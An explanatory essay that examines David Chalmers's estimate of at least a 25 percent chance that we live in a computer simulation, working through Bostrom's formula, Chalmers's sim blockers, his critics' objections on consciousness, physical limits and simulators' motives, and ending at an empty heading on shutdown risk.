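# David Chalmers's 25 percent credence that we live in a simulation, and his critics

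## Bostrom's simulation argument and how Chalmers revised it

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers argues that we cannot rule out that we are living in a computer simulation, and he puts the chance that we are at "at least 25 percent or so". Chalmers is a philosopher at New York University, best known for the "hard problem" of consciousness (why physical processes in a brain come with experience). In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+*, he called any such estimate extremely speculative, and he got to 25 percent by multiplying two rough guesses of a half. Those guesses are based on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003 and that Chalmers adopted and partly revised.

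The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living, and always have lived, in a computer simulation. Chalmers states two conditions that Bostrom left implicit. The simulation has to be lifelong, or at least go back as far as we can remember, so a person who entered one yesterday doesn't count. Somebody also has to have designed it, which rules out a program that arose at random. On Chalmers's account, a person is in a simulation if their sensory inputs come from it and their motor outputs affect it, wherever their brain is. Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, therefore lives in a simulation even though his biological brain is in a pod outside it.

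Chalmers calls anyone in a simulation a sim, and anyone else a nonsim. Neo is a biosim, a sim with a biological brain connected to the simulation. A pure sim's brain is itself part of the simulation. The difference bears on the probability, because the supply of biological brains is limited, whereas pure sims need only a program and a computer to run it. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, accordingly takes the statistical argument to support mainly the hypothesis that we are pure sims. (That version also carries a burden that biosims escape, since a simulated brain would have to be conscious.)

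A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Chalmers's credence in the simulation hypothesis is about 0.25 or more. He also holds what he calls simulation realism, the view that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are still real and most of our beliefs about them are true. A simulated table would be a real table ultimately made of digital processes. This view lets Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, take the hypothesis seriously without concluding that we know nothing about the external world.

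In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book published in Nautilus, Chalmers argues that any evidence against the simulation hypothesis could itself be simulated, including the forest outside and the family cat. That may show that we can't prove we aren't in a simulation, but it gives no reason for a credence as high as 25 percent. Nobody can prove that they aren't a brain in a vat either, but Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that if such brains are rare compared with brains in skulls, we have no reason to seriously doubt that ours is in a skull. Our credence should therefore depend on the proportion of people who are simulated, which Bostrom's 2003 paper tried to assess.

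### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom starts from civilizations at roughly our level of technology. Some of them may reach a "posthuman" stage, by which he means technological maturity, with enormous computing power. Some of those may then run ancestor simulations: simulations of their own evolutionary history, or variations on it, with conscious people inside. He wants to know f_sim, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, gives the formula as:

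f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number of such simulations that an interested civilization runs. The 1 in the denominator is the single unsimulated history that each civilization has. (Bostrom's longer version also has a term for the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. He gives every simulation the same number of people as the original history, so the term cancels.)

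Suppose that only one civilization in a hundred survives to become posthuman, that one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in running ancestor simulations, and that each of those runs a million. Then f_P = 0.01, f_I = 0.01 and N_I = 1,000,000. Their product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Out of 10,000 civilizations, for example, 100 would become posthuman and one of those would run simulations, producing a million simulated histories alongside 10,000 unsimulated ones.

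The number of simulations is easy to confuse with the number of simulated individuals. In his review of *Reality+*, Yuval Avnur (2022) summarizes the reasoning as saying that if even one advanced civilization in a million creates sims, it could create trillions of them, vastly outnumbering the nonsims. A trillion individual sims would not be enough, because a million civilizations with a billion people each already contain a thousand trillion nonsims. The reasoning works if the trillion refers to simulations, which are what N_I counts, and each contains a whole population.

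Bostrom takes N_I to be very large because a mature civilization would have so much computing power. If N_I is a million, f_sim drops to one half only if f_P times f_I is as low as one in a million. If N_I is a billion, the product has to be as low as one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three possibilities must hold: almost no human-level civilizations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations, or f_sim is close to 1. In the third case, he infers, we are almost certainly sims. That inference uses an indifference principle, the rule that if we know what fraction of beings with experiences like ours are sims, our credence that we are sims should equal that fraction.

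Bostrom thinks his argument is basically sound but does not establish which of its three possibilities is true, although people often take him to have argued that we live in a simulation. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to be more specific, partly because a number would suggest a precision he doesn't have. He also reports that many people who hear the argument find it obvious which possibility is true, but they disagree about which one.

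### What Chalmers changed

Chalmers describes himself as broadly sympathetic to the argument, and some of his objections are about how Bostrom counts people. Bostrom counts everyone who lives before the posthuman stage as having human-type experiences, which is doubtful for people in the distant past. He also assumes that every simulation covers the entire population, though many would probably be more local. Chalmers thinks these mistakes change the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude, and that the argument still works if its original margin for error was large enough.

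That proviso matters because a merely large N_I isn't enough when survival and interest are as rare as they are in the worked example. If the number of sims in that example were cut by a factor of 100, the ratio of sims to nonsims would fall from 100:1 to 1:1, and f_sim would fall from 99 percent to 50 percent. If each interested civilization had run a billion simulations, the same cut would still leave a thousand sims for every nonsim.

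An infinite universe poses another technical problem. If it contains infinitely many sims and infinitely many nonsims, the fraction has no defined value. Bostrom proposes calculating the fraction using only the relevant observations inside a sphere around a starting point, then finding the value it approaches as the sphere grows without limit. If we are in a simulation, the starting point is the computer at the bottom level of reality that runs it. Chalmers thinks a repair like this might work.

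A more consequential change is that Chalmers counts all simulations that contain humanlike beings, not only ancestor simulations, because a being with experiences like ours could exist in a simulation unrelated to the simulators' own history. This can only raise the number of sims. Bostrom focused on ancestor simulations because he considers the method more solid for them, since it is less clear that an indifference principle applies across observers who differ greatly from one another.

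Chalmers deals with this through his definition of "humanlike". A humanlike being, simulated or not, has experiences broadly like ours. He calls a feature of experience a sim sign if it makes it more likely that one is simulated, and a nonsim sign if it makes it less likely. Humanlike beings share all our major signs of both kinds. The computer scientist Julian Togelius suggested to him that quantum mechanics might be a sim sign, since on some versions reality becomes determinate only when someone is conscious of it, which could save a simulator computation. Humanlike beings need not be copies of actual people, because Chalmers requires only a simulation of a way that a human being might have been. He also notes that real brains are too noisy to depend on infinite precision.

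The most serious correction to the formula concerns the nonsims. Bostrom's denominator counts only sims and people who live before the posthuman stage. But a posthuman civilization might build conscious robots that live in the unsimulated world, or re-enact human history with biological people on terraformed planets. If such beings have experiences like ours, they should be counted as nonsims. Suppose that in the worked example they outnumber the original population by a thousand to one. There are then 1,001 nonsims for every 100 sims, and f_sim falls from 99 percent to about 9 percent. Chalmers thinks physical resource considerations make it reasonable to expect more sims than this, but he grants that this is a substantive extra assumption, and the formula does not establish it.

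Chalmers also questions why Bostrom's conclusion allows for some doubts while his assumptions rule out others. Bostrom lists as possibilities that civilizations might die out or lose interest in running simulations. But he assumes that the universe offers enough computing power and that substrate independence is true, meaning that a mind, including conscious experience, can exist in materials other than living brain tissue. If substrate independence is false, every civilization could survive and run a million simulations, and there would still be no pure sims with experiences. None of Bostrom's three possibilities covers this case, so someone who doubts substrate independence has to reject the argument at the outset. Chalmers finds the division fairly arbitrary and moves all such doubts into the conclusion.

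### Chalmers's version and the sim blockers

The resulting argument, as Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, states it, has two premises:

1. Unless there are sim blockers, sims make up most of the humanlike beings.
2. If sims make up most of the humanlike beings, then we are probably sims ourselves.
3. So, unless there are sim blockers, we are probably sims ourselves.

A sim blocker is anything that would stop most humanlike beings from being sims. This definition is so broad that it makes premise 1 nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on whether any blockers exist. Premise 2 relies on the indifference principle.

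Two of the blockers on Chalmers's list would make humanlike sims impossible. *Intelligent sims are impossible* would be true if no program could reproduce human-level thought, perhaps because some of the brain's physics is not computable. *Conscious sims are impossible* would be true if no program could have experiences, even one that behaved just like a person. A program without experiences would not count as a humanlike sim.

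*Sims take too much computer power* means that sims could exist in principle, but would need so much computing power that few are created. *Nonsims will die before creating sims* and *Nonsims will choose not to create sims* are Bostrom's two alternatives in Chalmers's wording. *Simulators will avoid creating conscious sims* is easy to confuse with the second of these, but here civilizations do run many simulations, for purposes such as science or prediction, and take care that nobody inside has experiences. Bostrom's f_I could then be high while the number of humanlike sims stayed near zero.

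Chalmers adds two more in the appendices. *More nonsims than sims will be created* covers the robots and the later humans. In that case, sims would be in the minority even if simulators created as many of them as Bostrom imagines.

*We are alone* is the case in which the galaxy holds no humanlike nonsims except us, and we happen never to make humanlike sims. Chalmers concedes that this could be counted as extinction or choice, but he finds it more plausible in advance than Bostrom's versions, which require a great many civilizations to die out or choose not to make sims. In an invented example, if each of 1,000 civilizations independently has a 1 percent chance of ever making sims, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000, compared with 99 percent for a single civilization.

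Chalmers's preferred conclusion combines these points into three alternatives. We should be highly confident that we are sims, or that humanlike sims are impossible, or that they are possible but few humanlike nonsims will create them. A critic who doubts that anyone would bother to make sims is therefore not yet disagreeing with him. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith questioned the simulators' motives, Chalmers replied that this possibility was already one of the alternatives, and that Godfrey-Smith had given no reason to put much more credence in it than in our being sims.

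### Where "high confidence" belongs

Chalmers's last correction is to the argument's logic, and it affects how to read any number the argument produces. In his terms, Bostrom concludes that either there are sim blockers or we should be highly confident that we are sims. Chalmers points out that this doesn't follow from the premises. The premises support high confidence in the combined claim "there are sim blockers or we are sims", and high confidence that we are sims *on the condition that* there are no blockers.

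Suppose my credence that there are sim blockers is 0.75, and I am 0.99 confident that we are sims if there are none. Then my credence that either there are sim blockers or we are sims is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.9975. My credence that we are sims is only 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.25 (ignoring the small chance that blockers exist and we are among the few sims anyway). Now suppose there are in fact no blockers, but I don't know this. Then "there are sim blockers" is false. "I should be highly confident that we are sims" is also false, because my evidence supports only about 25 percent confidence. So both halves of Bostrom's conclusion are false, even though I have accepted everything that led up to it.

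Bostrom could probably accept the revision without giving up much. His FAQ states the third possibility as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", but it also says the argument should raise our credence that at least one of the three possibilities is true, and it recommends giving each a non-negligible share of that credence. This advice makes sense if the third possibility is a claim about the world, such as that most beings like us are sims, but it is odd if that possibility is already a claim about how confident we should be.

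A person can therefore accept the argument and hold a very different credence from Chalmers's. Someone who is 99 percent sure that there are sim blockers can grant both of his premises and put the chance that we are sims at about 1 percent.

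## How Chalmers reaches 25 percent and what the number commits him to

Chalmers multiplies two guesses, which correspond to two kinds of sim blocker. One kind would make conscious humanlike sims impossible, and the other would leave them possible but rare. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he puts the chance that such sims are possible (the possibility estimate) at 50 percent or more. He also puts the chance that, if they are possible, many of them will exist (the creation estimate) at 50 percent or more. The product is at least a 25 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims, in which case we are probably sims too.

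He says "at least" because he treats each 50 percent figure as a minimum, and he is more than 50 percent confident that conscious humanlike sims are possible. The "or so" is also justified, because even if both conditions hold, we are only probably sims. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Virtual reality, simulation theory, consciousness, and identity (with David Chalmers)* (2023), he supposed that one unsimulated population in ten creates a thousand simulated ones, which makes the chance of being a sim about 99 percent. Multiplying 25 percent by 0.99 gives 24.75 percent.

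The 75 percent chance that there are sim blockers also adds a little to the total. In his appendices, Chalmers extends the indifference principle to cases where the fraction of sims is unknown. My credence that I am a sim should then equal the *expected* fraction, which is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If sims still make up 1 percent of humanlike beings on average where there are sim blockers, that adds 0.75 × 0.01, or 0.0075, and the total comes to 0.255. Biosims add something too, because we could be biosims even if consciousness has to be biological, as Chalmers points out in the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*.

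When Chalmers multiplies his two estimates for the Future of Life Institute, he assumes that they are "roughly independent". He doesn't need to. The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other *given* the first:

P(possible and many) = P(possible) × P(many, given possible)

The creation estimate already includes the condition "if they are possible", so the multiplication is valid whether or not the two questions are related.

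The feasibility of sims and the motivation to create them are probably related, which makes the creation estimate harder to make. Godfrey-Smith (2024) notes in *Simulation Scenarios* that the two are connected because a harder project needs a more committed simulator. Anyone estimating how many sims there would be, if they are possible, therefore has to allow for the case in which they are possible but require enormous resources.

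The product is quite sensitive to what goes into it:

| Possibility estimate | Creation estimate | Chance that most humanlike beings are sims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 71% | 71% | about 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

If two claims each seem more likely than not, the product of their probabilities can still easily be well below a half. The 75 percent row corresponds to Chalmers's remark on Clearer Thinking that one might give at least a 25 percent chance to sims not being conscious, which would cap the possibility estimate at 75 percent.

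### How firmly he holds it, and what others say

Chalmers doesn't hold to the 25 percent figure very firmly. On the same podcast he said not to take the numbers too seriously, and he later used his own 25 percent to illustrate why some philosophers dislike this kind of reasoning. To them, naming a figure looks like "specious precision", and one can always ask why the inputs were 50 percent and not something else. He told Nautilus that it is hard to put a probability on the hypothesis at all. The trade publication NAB Amplify quotes him telling the magazine *Philosophy Now* that he wouldn't call it "likely" that we are in a simulation, but that he speculates there is at least a 25 percent chance. He didn't go as far as calling it unlikely, but the remark suggests that he doesn't put the total much above 50 percent, even though his two minimums would allow it.

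Chalmers does not seem to have published a revised figure in 2025 or 2026. In *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), a June interview on Why Is This Happening?, he said he suspects it is very likely that within 50 years there will be AI systems that people commonly recognize as conscious. If that recognition were correct, it would somewhat support the possibility estimate by showing that consciousness doesn't need a biological brain. It would not show whether a program could have experiences like ours.

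Bostrom's early figures were close to Chalmers's. The host of Clearer Thinking recalled that Bostrom gave the hypothesis about 20 percent, an estimate Chalmers called "not bad." Other accounts put Bostrom's early figure nearer a third, which is also the result of splitting credence evenly between his three possibilities.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) is much more doubtful. In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, he gives a credence of about 0.1 to 1 percent, which he considers small but high enough to worry about. Someone who kept Chalmers's 50 percent for possibility would need a creation estimate of 0.2 to 2 percent to arrive at that range.

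Godfrey-Smith goes lower still. Chalmers suggested to him that even a sceptic should put each estimate at 10 percent, which would leave a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims, enough to take the hypothesis seriously. Godfrey-Smith accepts 10 percent for possibility, at least if "humanlike" is understood broadly. But he thinks even 1 percent is too high for creation, so the two multiply to less than 0.1 percent. His possibility estimate is a fifth of Chalmers's minimum, but his creation estimate is less than a fiftieth of it. They therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone would make sims in huge numbers, although the argument over consciousness gets more attention.

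### What the number is for

In *Reality+*, Chalmers uses the probability to support his claim that we cannot know we are not in a simulation. Many philosophers could accept his point that any evidence that we aren't in a simulation could itself be simulated, and still say they know they aren't in one, because knowing something doesn't normally require ruling out every conceivable alternative.

They have several ways of defending this. One is the abductive response, on which an ordinary external world is the best explanation of our experiences. Contextualists hold that "know" has looser standards in everyday conversation than in a philosophy seminar, so "I know I'm not in a simulation" can be true when said in everyday conversation. Epistemic externalists hold that a belief can be knowledge because of facts outside the believer's mind, such as whether it was formed in a reliable way, even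 if the believer can't demonstrate those facts. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 22 percent chose the abductive response to scepticism as the strongest, 19 percent the externalist one and 11 percent the contextualist one. The most popular choice, with 23 percent, was the pragmatic response that we have to hold beliefs about the world in order to act.

Chalmers thinks the simulation argument weakens all of these, because it turns a merely conceivable scenario into a serious possibility. Suppose that a quarter of the trains on my line are late today and I have no information about mine. I might believe that my train will be on time, and I might be right, but I wouldn't *know* it, even by the loose standards of casual conversation. He argues that if there is a 25 percent chance that we are sims, a belief that we are not is in a similar position. The philosopher Christopher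 Peacocke claims that perception lets us know we are not in a simulation. In reply, Chalmers says that the simulation argument plays a "crucial role" in his full case.

The case doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 25 percent. In his précis of the book, Chalmers asks only for a "non-negligible" probability, which is presumably why he is relaxed about the figure. But it is not clear how low it can go. I can know where I parked my car this morning even though thieves sometimes steal cars. If ordinary knowledge can survive a risk of one in a thousand, then someone at the bottom of Schwitzgebel's range could say that they know they are not a sim in the same everyday way. They would still have to answer the original point about simulated evidence, but the probability would add little to it.

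A critic can also resist Chalmers's estimate by starting with a low credence that we live in a simulation, before looking at any statistics. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers an argument that rationality requires giving negligible credence to scenarios in which our experiences radically deceive us. If simulations deceive us in this way, they should get negligible credence too. Schwarz finds this a little too quick, because on Chalmers's simulation realism, simulations need not radically deceive us.

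So a view about what is real also helps protect the probability, but only for simulations that contain more or less the world we think we live in. If the simulation is a single room that started five minutes ago, most of what I believe about my past and about other countries is false, whether or not digital tables are real.

### Large and small simulations

Schwitzgebel thinks simulations like that could account for much of the 25 percent. If we are sims, he says, we should give a substantial share of our credence to the possibility that our world is too small or too brief to contain most of what we care about, including a reasonably long past and future and billions of people. He doesn't settle on a share, but mentions 10, 50 and 90 percent as candidates.

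One of his examples is a simulation of a single city. Everyone in it exists and has real conversations, but nothing exists beyond the city's edge. Residents who travel past the edge disappear, and come back with false memories of being somewhere else. He also describes a simulation of a few dozen people in a room listening to a philosophy talk, which lasts only as long as the talk. Nobody there will check the fossil record, and if someone looks up the sports news on their phone, the simulators can fake it for a few minutes.

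Chalmers finds it hard to make sense of a simulation of New York alone. If he returns there from San Francisco with detailed memories of the trip, something has to generate them, and the obvious way is to simulate San Francisco. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, whatever supplies Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation would have to be close to a full simulation of him. The same is true of everyone else New Yorkers talk to, and of the people those people talk to, so the simulation soon contains billions of people again. Chalmers therefore divides his credence mainly between large simulations, covering at least most of the Earth, and tiny ones, such as one person thinking about philosophy in a room for a few minutes.

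Schwitzgebel had suggested that the simulators could tolerate mistakes and rewrite people's memories whenever someone noticed one. Chalmers sets such cases aside as mind control, which he regards as a separate sceptical problem. That is reasonable if the question is whether simulation itself threatens our knowledge. But the 0.5 × 0.5 calculation does not exclude sims with edited memories. If such beings exist and have experiences like ours, part of the 25 percent is the probability that we are among them.

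Chalmers has a different reply to the tiny simulations, which is to count people. Suppose there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people. Almost all *simulations* are then small, but a thousand times as many *people* live in the large ones, so a sim should be about 99.9 percent confident of being in a large simulation. Chalmers uses the same reasoning to get from "most humanlike beings are sims" to "we are probably sims", so anyone who accepts it there has some reason to accept it here.

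Schwitzgebel accepts that the numbers matter, but answers that the resources a simulation needs might matter more. Today we simulate many small scenarios, and our planet-sized models, such as climate models, include people only as aggregates. Chalmers replies that he has already allowed for resources, since they are the reason for supposing that there are a million small simulations for each large one.

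That is correct as far as it goes, but the conclusion depends on the million. At a billion small simulations for each large one, the two kinds hold equal numbers of people, and above that most sims are in small ones. Chalmers acknowledges this limit, and it may be easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose that simulators pay by the minute for each person they simulate, and that they spend as much on small simulations as on large ones. A billion people who each live for a century would cost as much as about ten million billion people who each exist for five minutes. People in small simulations would then outnumber people in large ones by about ten million to one. (If one counts minutes of experience instead of people, the two come out equal.)

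Chalmers has a reason to doubt the supposition that simulators would devote equal resources to large and small simulations. Large simulations have obvious scientific and predictive uses, but it is unclear why anyone would want to simulate people who have few memories and vanish after a few minutes. His reply therefore depends on a guess about what simulators want as well as on arithmetic.

The arithmetic is also much less useful to him for simulated cities. If a simulated city has ten million inhabitants, a hundred such cities contain as many people as one simulation of a billion, so the limit is a hundred cities, not a billion. For cities, he has to rely on the argument about memories and video calls.

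Chalmers holds all this tentatively, and allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one. Combined with the 25 percent, that implies an overall credence of about 2.5 percent in a small simulation, which is higher than Schwitzgebel's credence in a simulation of *any* size. So although Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic about what kind of simulation it would be, on these figures Chalmers has more reason to worry about small ones.

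### Simulations with one conscious person

The philosopher Grace Helton raises a related possibility, a simulation of ordinary size in which only one person has a mind. Simulators might prefer this because it is more efficient or avoids creating billions of people who can suffer. The objection about San Francisco doesn't apply here if the apparent people elsewhere could supply all the phone calls and memories without being conscious, but Chalmers isn't sure that they could.

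His main reply is again a counting argument. Chalmers imagines a million simulations that each contain one conscious person and 999,999,999 others who are not conscious, and one more simulation in which all billion people are conscious. That one simulation contains a thousand times as many conscious people as the other million combined.

The reply is stronger here than it is against tiny simulations, because a one-mind world has to produce convincing behavior for a billion people and might require nearly as many resources as a fully conscious one. If simulators nevertheless made only one-mind worlds, there would be very few conscious sims. A hundred such worlds for every unsimulated population of a billion would mean a hundred conscious sims for every billion nonsims. We would then almost certainly be nonsims, so the simulation hypothesis would lose most of its probability, and so would the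 possibility that each of us is alone. Chalmers grants that simulations may still make it slightly more likely that other people lack minds, and that this perhaps gives each of us some reason to hope we are not in a simulation.

### Charities and wills

A credence of 25 percent ought to make some practical difference. Godfrey-Smith calls it a big number, surely big enough to affect decisions whose results we rarely see, such as voting, giving to charity and writing a will. He asks whether it would make sense for people to give money to protect places they are sure never to visit. If they live in a simulation that doesn't include those places, their donation protects nothing, and they will never find out.

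He adds that the answer presumably depends on how the 25 percent divides between kinds of simulation. On Chalmers's figures, the effect is modest. If there is a 2.5 percent chance that the forest doesn't exist, donating $1,000 to it has the same expected value as donating $975 to a forest that certainly exists. But if 90 percent of the 25 percent went to small simulations, the chance that the forest doesn't exist would be 22.5 percent, and the same donation would be worth $775. That could lead someone to give to a shelter down the road instead. A will also depends on the world continuing after its writer dies, and simulators could switch off a large simulation as well as a small one.

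Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute that he mostly goes on living as before and doesn't factor the possibility in. He compared it to quantum mechanics, which is just as hard to integrate into ordinary life. He told Nautilus that even if we discovered we were in a simulation, he expects life would go back to normal after a while, perhaps with a few changes. That expectation makes sense for a large simulation that keeps running, where on his view the forest and the heirs are real. But in a small or brief one, the forest may not exist and the heirs may never inherit anything.

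## Are conscious simulations possible, and would anyone make many?

Chalmers's estimate of the chance that conscious simulations are possible depends on whether a program can have experiences. Avnur calls the claim that a program can have them a crucial step in the argument, and complains that Chalmers should have discussed it and the objections to it more fully. He adds that readers can accept that we might be in a simulation while rejecting Chalmers's estimate of the chances.

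Chalmers starts with his own brain, the only one he knows to be conscious. He imagines a perfect simulation of it, covering every cell and every physical process that affects how it works. If that simulation is conscious, there is no general reason why digital systems can't be.

Chalmers argues that a simulated brain would be conscious by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. He told Nautilus that consciousness could then fade away, vanish at some point, or last throughout, and that he finds the last most plausible. Fading would be strange because the chips keep the person's behavior the same, so someone who saw almost nothing would go on describing a vivid sunset. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from fully conscious to not conscious at all.

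Chalmers calls the resulting silicon brain "akin to" a simulation. Its chips sit where the neurons were and send signals to their neighbors, whereas a pure sim's neurons are entries in a computer's memory. A further argument is therefore needed to show that a pure sim could be conscious too.

### Timing, noise and brain waves

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, objects to the word "perfect". If a chip takes a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaced, the copy works slightly differently from the original. Copies can be more or less similar to a brain, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask how exact the timing must be for a copy to count as perfect. He says an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is still a different experience, even if the person can't tell the two apart.

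He thinks this undermines the replacement argument, which assumes that behavior stays exactly the same. New parts would slightly change the brain's timing, and a hand might move a millimeter further than it would have. As more neurons are replaced, the changes add up, and there is no longer a good reason to assume that experience continues.

Chalmers replies that a simulation only has to be humanlike. Because of biological noise, any neuron could have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did, and the person would still have behaved like a human being. A simulation therefore needs to match a brain's timing only as closely as the noise allows, and it could include the noise too. He says the replacement argument also needs only that people go on behaving in a humanlike way and don't start reporting that their experiences are fading.

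Godfrey-Smith answers that he was criticizing the argument for substrate independence, where Chalmers used perfect simulation as a premise, and that he never said the simulation hypothesis required perfect copies. In another passage of *Reality+*, for example, Chalmers says that a perfect simulation of his brain and body "will behave exactly like me". Showing that the simulation hypothesis doesn't require perfect copies therefore doesn't repair the argument for substrate independence.

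Godfrey-Smith's objection works against the version of the argument he attacked, but a weaker version seems to survive. The timing of a person's neurons varies from moment to moment without making their experience fade. If the timing of the chips varies no more than that, timing alone gives little reason to expect fading. What the parts are made of could still matter, and the variation in timing has no bearing on that.

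Chalmers suspects that replacing neurons with chips will be possible, perhaps within decades, and that it will provide evidence about whether simulations can be conscious. That evidence might be less decisive than it sounds, because chips that preserve behavior also preserve what people say about their experiences. Patients would report that nothing had changed whether or not it had. Chalmers would still have to argue that a clear-headed person couldn't be so wrong about their own mind.

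Godfrey-Smith also offers an account of what experience depends on, drawing on the work of the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen. Neurons communicate by firing, but brains also have slower electrical oscillations, in which ions move across cell membranes without making a neuron fire. The oscillations make neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing affects the oscillations. A neuron can be part of one group's activity if it fires at one moment, and part of another's if it fires slightly earlier or later.

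Godfrey-Smith thinks that if experience depends on these oscillations, a conscious computer would need some version of them. Storing a voltage for each point in the brain and updating the numbers very quickly would only *represent* the oscillations. He grants that people can say a simulation would have the real thing, but he sees no reason to believe them.

Chalmers replies that a running computer is a physical system whose parts affect one another in real patterns of oscillation. He thinks it can therefore have the same causal structure as the brain at some level of abstraction, rather than merely describe it. The disagreement is then about which level matters. For example, two simulated neurons may fire together at the level of the program, while at the level of the hardware an ordinary computer's processor updates them one after the other.

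Chalmers favors functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organized, not what it is made of, but he treats biological views as serious possibilities. Godfrey-Smith says he can't show that substrate independence is false, only that the usual reasons for believing it are bad. That criticism alone wouldn't justify a low estimate of the chance that conscious simulations are possible, since a claim can be true even if people believe it for bad reasons. His estimate of 10 percent therefore depends a good deal on his bet about biology.

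### Consciousness as a basic feature of matter

In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) challenge substrate independence using two theories that Chalmers has explored. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness, or some simpler ingredient of it, is a fundamental property of the physical world, like mass or charge. Panqualityism is the view that qualities such as greenness exist throughout the physical world, whether or not anyone experiences them. On this view, grass is literally green, and its greenness becomes part of an experience when a conscious being perceives it.

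They argue that if either theory is true, it may matter which physical quantities a brain works with. They also think brains increasingly look like analogue devices, which work with continuously varying quantities, whereas digital computers work with separate values. In their example, a digital model of a mercury thermometer can calculate how far the mercury would expand, but nothing in the computer expands. A digital brain might likewise calculate what a real brain would do yet have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. An analogue machine might do better, but it might have to be an actual brain to reproduce all of our experiences.

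That would leave only biosims, and Summers and Arvan expect few of those to have lives like ours. People usually want virtual worlds where they can be wizards or action heroes. It is hard to see why many members of an advanced civilization would choose an ordinary life, with its boredom and illness and no obvious way to quit except death. Godfrey-Smith adds that biosims take a lot of resources because they have bodies to feed. He points out that it makes no sense for the machines in *The Matrix* to use people as a source of electricity, since food is already a good store of energy.

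The weak point is the step from these theories of consciousness to the need for a biological brain. A silicon chip is also made of particles with mass and charge, so if such particles carry the ingredients of consciousness, the chip has them too. Ruling out pure sims requires a further claim, that only analogue processes can combine those ingredients into experiences like ours. Summers and Arvan don't claim to know this, and they allow that substrate independence might hold even if panpsychism is true.

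They also discuss the awkward possibility that we are already pure sims, in which case the experiences that make panpsychism attractive are digital. They reply that physicists have not found our world to be digital, and that even if physicists did, consciousness might be analogue.

The effect on Chalmers's 25 percent estimate could be fairly small. Someone might think there is a 40 percent chance that one of the two theories is true and, if so, an even chance that digital minds are impossible. That would take 20 percentage points off the probability that digital minds are possible, which could still be as high as 80 percent.

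### Physical limits

Conscious programs would also be rare if running them took too much energy. Vazza (2025) calculates in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* that a universe like ours could not usefully simulate even a coarse version of the Earth. If the simulation had to track the high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet, a single simulated second would take geological ages, even on a computer made from a black hole. He concedes that simulators in a universe with very different physical constants might be able to run such a simulation.

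Bostrom replies that simulators could leave out whatever nobody is observing, and Edge and Brown (2026) make the same point in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. A simulator could invent a plausible reading for the neutrino detector without tracking neutrinos through the Earth. Vazza's result therefore limits detailed simulations of planets more than it limits simulations of people.

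Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further and call the simulation hypothesis logically impossible. They rely on Gödel's theorem that some truths are unprovable in any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic. They conclude that a complete physics must contain something no algorithm can capture. If they were right, an algorithmic simulation would be impossible even if the simulators' universe had different physical constants.

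Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that limits on what we can prove don't limit what we can run on a computer. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. No algorithm can work out how every starting pattern will end up, but a computer can easily run the game step by step. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that nature does something no computer can calculate.

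### What simulators would want

Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone would make sims in large numbers. A research project could simulate a small area for a short time, and a world with as much suffering as ours would be rather sadistic entertainment. He thinks the argument is much weaker if its defenders reply that nobody knows what simulators might want. The argument is meant to show that what we already believe about the world predicts a great many sims, and that prediction has a gap if the motive for making them is unexplained.

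Chalmers thinks people would make simulations for much the same reasons as they do today, such as science, engineering and prediction. If simulating whole universes took little computing power, scientists could run many with different laws to find out what kinds of universe are possible. He grants that ethical concerns, expense or lack of interest might outweigh these benefits.

The philosopher Preston Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that researchers would have a reason to run many simulations. Someone who wants to be entertained by the First World War needs only one simulation of it, but someone studying what caused the war would need a great many, in order to vary the starting conditions and look for trends.

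It is less obvious that the people in these simulations would need to be conscious. Greene argues that for simulated people to behave like real ones, the program has to carry out nearly the same processes as a human mind, so on a functionalist view they would be conscious. If Godfrey-Smith is right that consciousness depends on biology, the historian could get the same results without the simulated people feeling anything.

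This helps Chalmers somewhat, because the creation estimate already assumes that conscious sims are possible. If they are, accurate research on human behavior might well produce them by default. But the researchers would then have a serious moral reason to stop, since each new run of the war would kill millions more conscious people.

### The risk of being shut down

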